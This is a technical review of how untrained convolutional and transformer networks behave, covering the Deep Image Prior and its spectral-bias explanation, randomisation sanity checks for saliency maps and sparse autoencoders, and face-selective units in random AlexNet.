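The experiments with random filters fed photographs into a network and measured its responses. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, instead used a convolutional network to turn random numbers into a picture, and repaired damaged photographs this way. Countless clean pictures could have produced the same noisy or shrunken one, so every repair method needs some preference among them. Engineers usually express that preference as a formula, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, or train a network on many clean images. Ulyanov and colleagues trained their network on the damaged image alone.

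### Fitting one picture

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fill a stack of 32 maps, each as large as the desired picture, with random numbers. This input, z, stays fixed.
2. Build a convolutional network with about two million weights, θ, and draw the weights at random. The network has an hourglass shape: its early layers shrink the maps and its later layers enlarge them again (upsampling) until the output has the size of a picture.
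3. Compare the output with the damaged image x₀ and adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.
4. Stop after a chosen number of steps and keep the current output as the restored picture.

In symbols, the optimiser looks for

θ* = argmin E( f_θ(z); x₀ ), and the restored picture is x* = f_θ*(z).

The mismatch E depends on the damage. For removing noise, E is the squared difference ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖². For enlarging a small image, E measures the difference between that image and the output shrunk with a standard resizing formula. For filling in missing pixels, E includes only the pixels that survive.

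The network's contribution is clearest with missing pixels. If an optimiser adjusted the pixels directly, the missing ones would keep their starting values, because E does not depend on them. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so adjusting them to improve a known pixel also changes the missing ones.

A network with two million weights can reproduce almost any picture, including pure noise, so it is not obvious why it should remove noise. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. The error fell quickly for the photograph and its noisy version, and much more slowly for the shuffled pixels and the white noise. The shuffled picture has the same pixel values as the original, so only their arrangement can explain the difference in speed between the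 two.

Stopping early makes use of this difference. When the network was fitted to a cartoon damaged by JPEG compression, its output after 2,400 steps was free of the blocky artefacts, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced them. Ulyanov and colleagues call the network untrained, though it is so only in the sense that it learned from no picture other than the damaged one.

### Scores and failures

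Papers on image restoration report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error against the clean picture, so a gain of 10 dB means a tenth of the MSE. Ulyanov and colleagues tested denoising on nine colour images with noise of standard deviation 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, which gives the noisy images a PSNR of about 20.2 dB.

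| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Network, 1,800 steps | 29.22 dB |
| Network, averaging the outputs of the last steps | 30.43 dB |
| Network, averaging two runs as well | 31.00 dB |
| Non-local means, designed by hand | 30.26 dB |
| CBM3D, designed by hand | 31.42 dB |

The network alone cut the squared error to about an eighth. CBM3D did better, also without training images. It finds similar patches within the image and filters them together.

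The averaging improves the result more than the table suggests. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, reran the experiment and got 28.08 dB from plain gradient descent. Adding fresh noise to z at every step and averaging the outputs raised this to 30.33 dB. They chose the stopping step by checking the output against the clean picture, which is impossible in real use.

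For fourfold enlargement, the network scored 29.90 dB on the five test images of Set5. Bicubic interpolation, a standard resizing formula, scored 28.43 dB, and SRResNet, a network trained on many images, scored 32.10 dB. Ulyanov and colleagues judged that their method closes most of the visual gap between interpolation and trained networks, but it closes only two fifths of the gap in decibels. The proportion is about the same on the 14 images of Set14, where the network scored 27.00 dB, bicubic interpolation 26.05 and SRResNet 28.53.

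The method did best at filling in missing pixels. With half the pixels missing at random, it beat a method based on convolutional sparse coding on all 11 test images. It could also fill some large holes by continuing the textures around them. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to work where the missing region has to contain something meaningful, such as part of a face, since one damaged photograph does not show what the hidden part looks like.

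The results therefore support the claim that the architecture and the fitting procedure together favour smooth pictures whose parts resemble one another, strongly enough to be useful without training examples. The experiments did not measure the tuning of any unit, so they are not evidence that untrained networks contain edge detectors, although later work on transformers trained on simulated retinal waves cites them as such.

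### Coarse patterns come first

Ulyanov and colleagues showed that the network fits photographs faster than noise, but did not explain why. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, in gradual changes of brightness and colour, while white noise has equal energy at all frequencies. A network that fits low frequencies first would therefore recover much of a photograph before it reproduced much of the noise.

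Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, tested this on a one-dimensional signal, the sum of a wave with 5 cycles and a wave with 50. A convolutional network matched the slow wave after 45 steps and the fast one after 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit below, the network fitted both waves at the same rate. The order also depends on network size, since convolutional networks with 1,280 channels per layer generally fitted the fast wave first.

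If this explanation is right, the method should fail when the noise varies slowly and the picture has a lot of fine detail. Chakrabarty and Maji confirmed this by adding slowly varying noise to two such photographs. After 20 steps the network had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 steps it had fitted both, so no stopping point gave a clean picture.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, turned the argument into a proof for a small network. It has one hidden layer, at least twice as many channels as the image has pixels, and one fixed smoothing filter. They show that each frequency i has a strength σᵢ, which depends only on the fixed filter, and that after τ steps of size η the part of that frequency still left to fit is approximately

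(1 − ησᵢ²)^τ.

If ησ² is 0.1 for a coarse pattern and 0.001 for a fine one, then after 50 steps the network has fitted 99.5% of the coarse pattern and 5% of the fine one. After 5,000 steps it has fitted more than 99% of both. The strength of a smoothing filter falls quickly as the frequency rises, so for a time the output contains the coarse structure and little else.

If the clean signal consists only of the p lowest frequencies out of n, and the noise has total energy ς², the squared error at a well-chosen stopping time is at most a constant times (p/n)·ς². For a signal that occupies 1% of the frequencies, the error is at most that constant times 1% of the noise energy. The theorem does not cover the edges and textures in real photographs, which also contain high frequencies and which the method tends to blur.

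The same expression appeared in Chowers and Weiss's formula for trained first-layer filters, except that here the strengths come from a filter the designer chose rather than from the training images.

### What the random network produces before fitting

Cheng and colleagues proved that the output of a random convolutional generator with a noise input, before any optimisation, approaches a stationary Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. This is a random picture in which any set of pixel values has a joint Gaussian distribution, and the correlation between two pixels depends only on the offset between them. The correlations therefore describe the prior completely.

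For a block of convolution, ReLU and convolution, the correlation at each offset changes from cos θ to

(1/π) · ( sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ ).

White noise has zero correlation at every offset, so θ is π/2 and the formula gives 1/π, or 0.32. A second block raises it to 0.49. Each value applies equally to adjacent pixels and to pixels on opposite sides of the picture. In this limit, random convolutions alone do not make neighbours more alike than distant pixels, even though each filter covers a small neighbourhood.

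Upsampling a map by a factor of two stretches its pattern of correlations over twice the distance. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, networks with upsampling produced long-range correlations even from white noise. Samples from a network with 256 channels per layer looked nearly identical to samples from the matching Gaussian process. When they used the network and the Gaussian process to fill in missing pixels in a 64×64 image, the network's score approached that of the Gaussian process as the number of channels rose from 16 to 512. Whether the match holds after fitting in deeper networks is an open question.

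### Removing the spatial filters

If upsampling supplies the local structure, the generator should work without spatial filters. Heckel and Hand (2018), in *Deep Decoder*, built such a network. It starts from a small random array, typically 16×16, and repeats the same operations in each layer:

Bᵢ₊₁ = cn( ReLU( Uᵢ Bᵢ Cᵢ ) ).

The matrix Cᵢ holds almost all the adjustable weights and mixes the channels at each pixel separately, using the same weights for every pixel. Uᵢ doubles the width and height by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to an average of its neighbours, and cn rescales each channel. No weight connects one pixel to another, so pixels affect each other only through Uᵢ, which stays fixed during optimisation.

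Heckel and Hand explain that without the upsampling operator Uᵢ, shuffling the pixels of the random input shuffles the output in the same way, so the network can fit a scrambled photograph as well as an intact one. Weight sharing alone therefore gives no preference for natural images.

The default deep decoder has 25,536 or 100,224 parameters for a colour image with 786,432 numbers, too few to reproduce most noise however long the optimiser runs. Over ten test images it averaged 27.0 dB at denoising, against 25.1 dB for the deep image prior, and did worse only on the zebra and baboon images, which are full of fine texture. When Heckel and Hand replaced the pixelwise mixing with 3×3 filters and used fewer channels to keep the parameter count equal, the network represented images about 1 dB less accurately.

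Their proof that the decoder cannot fit noise gives a weaker result than the experiments. For a one-layer version with k channels, n₀ input positions and n output pixels, the network can, with high probability, fit at most a fraction 20·k²·log(n₀)/n of the noise energy. With 64 channels, a 16×16 input and a 512×512 grey image, this bound is 1.7, which excludes nothing because the fraction cannot exceed 1. With 16 channels the bound is 0.11, which does limit how much noise the network can fit, but a network that small also reproduces less of the photograph.

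### Convolution, upsampling or early stopping

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi compared fixed and learned filters. A generator with only fixed filters fitted a test image much faster than it fitted noise. A conventional generator with learned filters fitted the image only slightly faster than noise, and that small difference disappeared as they added parameters.

In *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested variants of a six-layer decoder. With upsampling and only pixelwise mixing, it still removed noise. Without upsampling, its performance dropped sharply, and shrinking the network did not make up for the loss. Adding learned spatial filters in place of upsampling removed some noise, but the network soon began to fit the noise as well, and it did so sooner when it had more layers.

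Upsampling by a factor of two amounts to inserting zeros between the existing values and then smoothing. The zeros add a mirrored copy of the map's frequencies at the high end of the spectrum, and the smoothing filter suppresses that copy. Liu and colleagues varied how strongly the filter suppressed it. The score on finely textured images peaked after 2,424 of 5,000 steps with weak suppression and after 4,957 with the strongest. The strongest filter also blurred the pictures and gave the worst scores. Transposed convolution, which upsamples with a learned filter, fitted noise sooner than bilinear interpolation did, because a learned filter need not smooth.

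The same mechanism explains two puzzling results in the original paper. Ulyanov and colleagues had found that deeper networks were better at filling in missing regions and that skip connections, which pass early maps directly to later layers, made the results much worse. Liu and colleagues found that skip connections make a deep network behave like a shallower one, probably by letting signals bypass some of the upsampling.

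Something other than upsampling could also produce the preference. Chakrabarty and Maji compared four networks on nine small noisy images, using each network's best score at any step.

| Network | Best score |
|---|---|
| Convolutional hourglass | 27.47 dB |
| Fully connected, 128 units per layer | 20.54 dB |
| Fully connected, 2,048 units per layer | 19.17 dB |
| Coordinate network | 27.58 dB |

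The coordinate network takes the position of a pixel as input and returns its colour. It has neither spatial filters nor upsampling, yet it matched the hourglass, probably because neighbouring pixels have nearly equal coordinates and so tend to get similar colours. The choice of nonlinear function matters. Luzi, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) found in *TITAN* that a coordinate network built on sine waves interpolates poorly between pixels. When they gave it a structure modelled on the deep decoder, its reconstruction of a medical scan from 30 measurements improved from 28.5 to 29.9 dB, close to the deep image prior's 30.5.

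These experiments indicate that fixed smoothing is the main source of the effect in convolutional generators. Learned convolutions add a weaker preference that fades in large networks. Early stopping is necessary when the network is large enough to fit the noise eventually, but it does not create the preference for natural images, since a network that fitted all frequencies at the same rate would have no good moment to stop.

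### The cost of having to stop

Cheng and colleagues found a way to avoid stopping training early. Their method adds random noise to every weight update and, after an initial period, averages the network's outputs over the rest of the run. The mismatch with the noisy picture then settles near the noise level instead of falling to zero. The method scored 30.81 dB on the nine colour images, half a decibel above their best version with early stopping.

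Most users still have to decide when to stop training without seeing the clean picture. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, start from an ideal case with two photographs of the same scene and independent noise. If the network fits one of them, its expected squared error against the other equals its error against the clean picture plus the noise variance, which is constant. Both errors are therefore lowest at the same training step. With only one photograph, they compare one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy input, because the channels share edges but have largely separate noise.

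On pictures of buildings with heavy Gaussian noise, an earlier stopping rule that monitors fluctuations in the output gave results 2.75 dB worse on average than stopping at the best step. The colour-channel rule came within 0.18 dB of the best step, which reached only 21.56 dB.

The stopping time is one of several choices through which other images can influence a supposedly data-free method. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that researchers typically still use data to tune the settings of untrained networks. Liu and colleagues choose the network's width for each image using classifiers they trained on labelled images. *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (2026) transfers settings between similar images. These choices carry far less information from other images than two million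 trained weights would.

### Generators with attention

Using a transformer would test how much the result depends on convolution, but most attempts keep some of the convolutional design. *Efficient Deep Image Prior with Spatial-Channel Attention Transformer* (2026) adds attention along rows, columns and channels to the original hourglass, which raised the score for fourfold enlargement from 29.89 to 30.21 dB on Set5 and from 27.00 to 27.11 dB on Set14. The network kept its downsampling and upsampling, and its attention blocks contain convolutions, so these small gains do not show what attention could do alone. *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior* (2026) drops convolution but gathers context by pooling, which still combines neighbouring values, though without learned weights.

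Liu and colleagues came closer to a direct test with Swin-UNet, an hourglass-shaped network of transformer blocks that enlarges its feature maps with learned layers. They replaced those layers with bilinear upsampling and fitted both versions to noisy images. The result agreed with their findings for convolutional networks, but they showed only example pictures, without scores. Swin blocks also restrict attention to small windows, so even this network had some locality built in.

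## Saliency maps that look the same after the weights are randomised

The built-in preferences of a convolutional network help it restore photographs, but they make it harder to find out what a trained network has learned. A picture that seems to explain the network may get its appearance from the architecture or the photograph. The main example is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly matter to a network's decision. A radiologist might use one to check that a classifier relies on the bone in an X-ray and not on a label in the corner.

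The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the input pixels. A classifier computes a score S for each class, and ∂S/∂x(i, j) is the rate at which that score changes as pixel (i, j) gets brighter. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, finds this rate for all pixels in one backward pass. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the map is the list of weights. In deep networks, gradient maps look grainy, and researchers have proposed many variants.

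| Method | How it computes the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image |
| Guided Backprop | Sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back |
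| GradCAM | Adds up the maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map |

### Two tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical formula that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. They therefore proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the network at all.

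The first test replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

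The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of them. This network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, they cannot explain how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the rank correlation of the pixel values, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero for gradient maps compared with random noise.

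Gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. For one X-ray of a child's hand, Guided Backprop produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate age and from the same architecture with completely random weights. Training on shuffled labels visibly changed the Guided Backprop maps, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

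With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. If four fifths of the pixels in an image of a digit are zero, gradient × input is zero at those pixels whatever the gradient is. Two such maps made from independent random gradients would have an unsigned rank correlation of about 0.98 and a signed one of about zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights.

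Adebayo and colleagues published their similarity scores as curves, while *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives numerical scores for newer methods in fully randomised networks. On VGG-16, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) kept the most of its original ranking, with an unsigned rank correlation of 0.341. LRP passes the class score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. On ResNet-50, two versions of LRP scored 0.254 and 0.250, about the same as integrated gradients. The gradient and GradCAM scored closest to zero on both networks.

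### Why one random filter draws edges

Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance to edge detection with a very small network, nearly the same as the pooled unit that prefers gratings but with a ReLU in place of the square. It applies one 3×3 filter w to a grey image, passes each response through a ReLU and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σ ReLU( r(i, j) ), where r(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b).

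Pixel (i, j) enters the response at position (i − a, j − b) with weight w(a, b). Let s be 1 where the response is positive and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU passes a change on unaltered where s is 1 and blocks it where s is 0, so the gradient is

∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · s(i − a, j − b).

This formula includes only the on-off pattern of the nine units around the pixel, not the pixel's brightness. In a flat region, all nine units receive the same input, so they are all on or all off. The gradient is then either the sum of the weights or zero, and is the same across the region. Near an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient takes different values.

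A row of pixels and two filters of width three show this. The brightness continues unchanged beyond both ends.

| | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Image | 1 1 1 1 5 5 5 5 |
| Response to the filter (2, −3, 2) | 1 1 1 9 −3 5 5 5 |
| Gradient for the filter (2, −3, 2) | 1 1 1 −1 4 −1 1 1 |
| Gradient for the filter (−2, 3, −2) | 0 0 0 −2 3 −2 0 0 |

The two filters are opposites, yet both maps are constant everywhere except at the step from 1 to 5.

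The result holds for nearly every filter. If all the weights are positive, however, every unit stays on and the map is uniform. For nine random weights centred on zero, the chance that all have the same sign is 1 in 256. Faint edges can also disappear. For example, the filter (2, −3, 2) marks a step only if the brighter side is more than twice as bright as the darker one.

This derivation covers one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that a similar effect might occur in deeper networks. It also concerns the plain gradient, which passed their tests in deep networks. For Guided Backprop, they cited a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, who showed that under certain conditions the method partly reconstructs the input image, even with random weights.

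### Does the outcome depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that even a good method could produce maps that look the same after randomisation because of the images used in the tests. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond most to the digit too, because nothing else is there. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

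They therefore built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five categories such as espresso and banana, the other from a second group that included baboon and payphone. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its Guided Backprop maps highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, while the maps from a random network highlighted both. Plain gradients gave the same result, as did both methods on digits with added shapes.

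Yona and Greenfeld's examples disprove the strong claim that Guided Backprop maps are independent of the weights. But they showed example pictures without similarity scores, and they designed their tasks so that trained and untrained networks would respond to different parts of the image. Someone inspecting an ordinary X-ray cannot count on such a difference, so the original warning still applies to that use. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map is useless for explaining a model if it does not depend on that model. They object that both methods pass the test once the confounding task is removed, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

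The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs. Guided Backprop was sensitive to the weights of EfficientDet-D0 but not to those of Faster R-CNN. The method removes negative gradients only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so it reduces to the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM score even as the pattern moved across the image.

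### Does randomising from the top leave too much intact?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by blurring the image regions that each map rated most important and measuring how far the class score fell. By this measure, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP were clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the randomisation tests had ranked the two groups in the opposite order.

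Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of zero with anything, so this factor almost vanishes and the method seems highly sensitive to the weights. A program that ignored both the image and the network and drew random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in the test.

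When only the upper layers are randomised, pixels that the trained lower layers ignore still cannot affect the output. Strong responses in the last trained layer also tend to remain influential. Suppose that one group of units responds at least K times as strongly as another group of the same size, and that the next layer has random weights. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is at most arctan(1/K)/π, which is about 3% for K = 10 and 10% for K = 3. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original pattern.

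Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the signal bypassed the random layer and the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a saliency map that barely changed was correct.

These arguments apply only while some trained layers remain, so they do not explain why the Guided Backprop maps of the hand X-ray were alike when every layer of the second network had random weights. Binder and colleagues accept that a change in the parameters should change the explanation, and recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

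Later versions of the test are meant to fix problems with its measurements. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes averaging over noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise. It also proposes a variant that measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random, instead of comparing two maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the saliency methods rather than the test. It compares the gradients for all labels, instead of using only the chosen label's, and removes the pixels this shows to be irrelevant. With this change, gradient × input and LRP pass both tests.

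### Vision transformers

The one-layer argument does not apply to a vision transformer. Each pixel affects the network only through the matrix E that turns its patch into a vector, so the gradient for the patch's pixels is Eᵀg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to that vector. If E is random, the map inside a patch is a weighted sum of random patterns, and nothing makes it follow the edges in the image. We would therefore expect untrained transformers to give noisy gradient maps without outlines.

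*Playing the network backward* reports that the gradient, SmoothGrad and an attention-based method called GAE scored closest to zero in the weight-randomisation test on ViT-B/16, the base-size transformer with 16×16 patches. The gradient also scored near zero on the convolutional networks, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the architectures. LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide the image into regions of similar pixels and estimate the importance of each region, had low rank correlations but a visual similarity of about 0.86 on both ViT-B/16 and VGG-16. Both methods compute the regions from the image alone, so changing the network does not alter the outlines.

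Attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights each patch, can pass or fail the randomisation test depending on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports such a case for a map built into a transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the map appeared to fail by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 with the original. But the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches was 0.109, about what chance would give, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is high for any two non-negative maps whose values vary little. For example, it is about 0.96 for two unrelated maps whose values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

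*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) provides only visual evidence. Its maps from DeiT-small, a smaller transformer, lose their structure as the attention layers' weights are randomised from the top down. Binder and colleagues' criticism of top-down randomisation applies here too, because every transformer block has skip connections.

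### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers who study language models have run into the same difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained on the activity of a larger one. A sparse autoencoder converts each activity vector x into a much longer list z of numbers called latents, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs x as a weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one meaningful feature, such as mentions of legal terms or DNA sequences.

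There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model writes a description of each one from text that activates it, then predicts from the description which other text will activate it. Accurate predictions give a high auto-interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score requires a trained model. They fitted autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

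In the larger models, trained and random weights had similar scores, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower, which fits Trenton Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the score differs between trained and random one-layer transformers. Networks trained on chess games also gave considerably better results than random ones.

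Random weights could preserve features already present in the input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Text already has this sparse structure, because any particular word is rare. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers can also increase sparsity, but left open whether preserving or increasing it matters more in real transformers.

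Heap and colleagues also found that the trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low, and many latents responded to only one token or a few. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the model has learned nothing.

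In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, fixing them at random values or keeping them close to random. These autoencoders reached an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a classifier that used only a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using the latents to edit one fact without changing others.

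The close matches come mostly from the loosest version, in which each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that one type of autoencoder explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the fact-editing score of another type fell from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.62. The experiment shows that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but it does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

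### What a random-weight control can establish

If a saliency map stays the same when every weight is random, it cannot help anyone find errors in what that network has learned on images of that kind. The map may still provide information about the architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues allow for uses where that is enough.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method an explanation, and Binder and colleagues' noise example shows why passing them is not enough. A similarity score that stays high after randomisation may be due to the architecture, multiplication by the input, an image with only one object, or a similarity measure that rates all smooth maps as alike. Applying the same measure to an edge detector, random noise and the image itself would separate several of these causes. For sparse autoencoders,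 equal average scores in trained and randomised models mean that the score is not evidence of learning, but individual latents in the trained model may still represent something it has learned.

Showing that a method finds the right answer requires a case where the answer is known, such as Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) created a case for language by training a five-layer model in which only a few neurons of each wide layer can be active at once, so that individual neurons specialise. They then tested which methods recovered those neurons. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, matched the neurons' directions with a cosine similarity 52.6% higher than that of sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct the output. A random network can't be used for this test because it has no learned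 neurons to recover.

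## Face and number units in untrained networks

Some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond more to faces than to other objects, and neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons depend on experience. Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas, but people blind from birth have brain regions that respond selectively to faces and other categories. Experimenters can rarely control everything an animal has seen, whereas a network with random weights has not been trained on any images. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for face-selective units in such networks. Other groups have looked for units that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots.

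### Counting face units in AlexNet

Baek and colleagues used only the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution and did not train them. The fifth layer has 43,264 units, arranged in 256 maps of 13 by 13. They showed the network 200 greyscale pictures from each of six categories (faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs), matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any other category in a rank-sum test with a threshold of P < 0.001. This test ranks the responses to two categories together and checks whether one category ranks higher than chance would explain.

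Across 100 random networks, the fifth layer contained 250 ± 63 face-selective units (mean and standard deviation). The table adds each layer's receptive field, calculated from AlexNet's filter sizes and strides. The images were 227 pixels wide.

| Layer | Face-selective units | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 11 |
| 2 | 0.047% | 51 |
| 3 | 0.491% | 99 |
| 4 | 0.534% | 131 |
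| 5 | 0.579% | 163 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that face selectivity requires a hierarchy of layers. Receptive field size may explain much of the pattern. A first-layer unit takes input from a patch too small to contain a face, and the tenfold jump comes where the field widens from 51 to 99 pixels.

The face units responded less to scrambled faces and to texforms, which keep the texture of a face but lose its arrangement, than to intact faces. The published effect sizes imply that a face drew a stronger response than a scrambled face in about 88% of pairings, and than a texform in about 83%. Baek and colleagues selected the units using pictures that included the scrambled faces but not the texforms, so the first comparison is partly circular. The preference also held for new faces from the same set, from other photograph collections and from a face-generating program. These controls make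 it unlikely that the units responded only to local details, such as an eye, or to a few particular pictures.

Another control varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value, which hardly changed the number of face units. This is weak evidence of robustness because, apart from the effect of secondary parts such as biases, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant multiplies its outputs by the same constant. The responses keep their order, so a rank test gives the same result. The number of face units also stayed about the same when uniform weights replaced Gaussian ones, which is a more informative change.

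### What the threshold lets through

Baek and colleagues did not correct their threshold for the number of units they tested. If no unit had any preference, each would pass with a probability of at most 0.001, so we would expect at most about 43 of the 43,264 units to pass by chance. The expected number is lower still, because only half of the chance results in a two-sided test favour faces and a unit has to prefer faces to every other category. The observed count is nearly six times 43, so chance does not explain it.

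The units in a network are not independent, because they share the layers below. If they were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 16 between networks, but the observed standard deviation was 63. Dependence makes the count more variable but does not raise the expected number of false positives.

However, exceeding chance does not require a face detector. The test assumes that faces and chairs produce the same distribution of responses, which is unlikely even for a random unit. Such a unit computes some fixed function of the picture, and the average of that function will usually differ between two categories whose pictures differ systematically. With 200 pictures per category, a unit passes once a random face produces a stronger response than a random chair about 60% of the time. This can be expressed in terms of the face-selectivity index,

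FSI = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √( (σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2 ),

where σ² is the variance of the responses. For bell-shaped responses, a difference of about 0.34 on this scale is enough to pass.

A unit could reach that level by slightly preferring a light oval with dark patches in its upper half. Matching the pictures for brightness, contrast, size and position preserves this layout, while scrambling a face destroys both the face and the layout. The controls therefore cannot distinguish a preference for faces from a preference for their coarse pattern of light and dark.

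The counts for other categories also suggest that the pictures matter a great deal. One example network had 772 units selective for horns, 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for only 39. Categories whose pictures formed tighter clusters in the fifth layer's responses had more selective units (correlation 0.59). Baek and colleagues suggest that faces produce many units because their configuration is simple, and that face selectivity may not be special. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the search to nine object categories, including monitors and beds, with similar matching.

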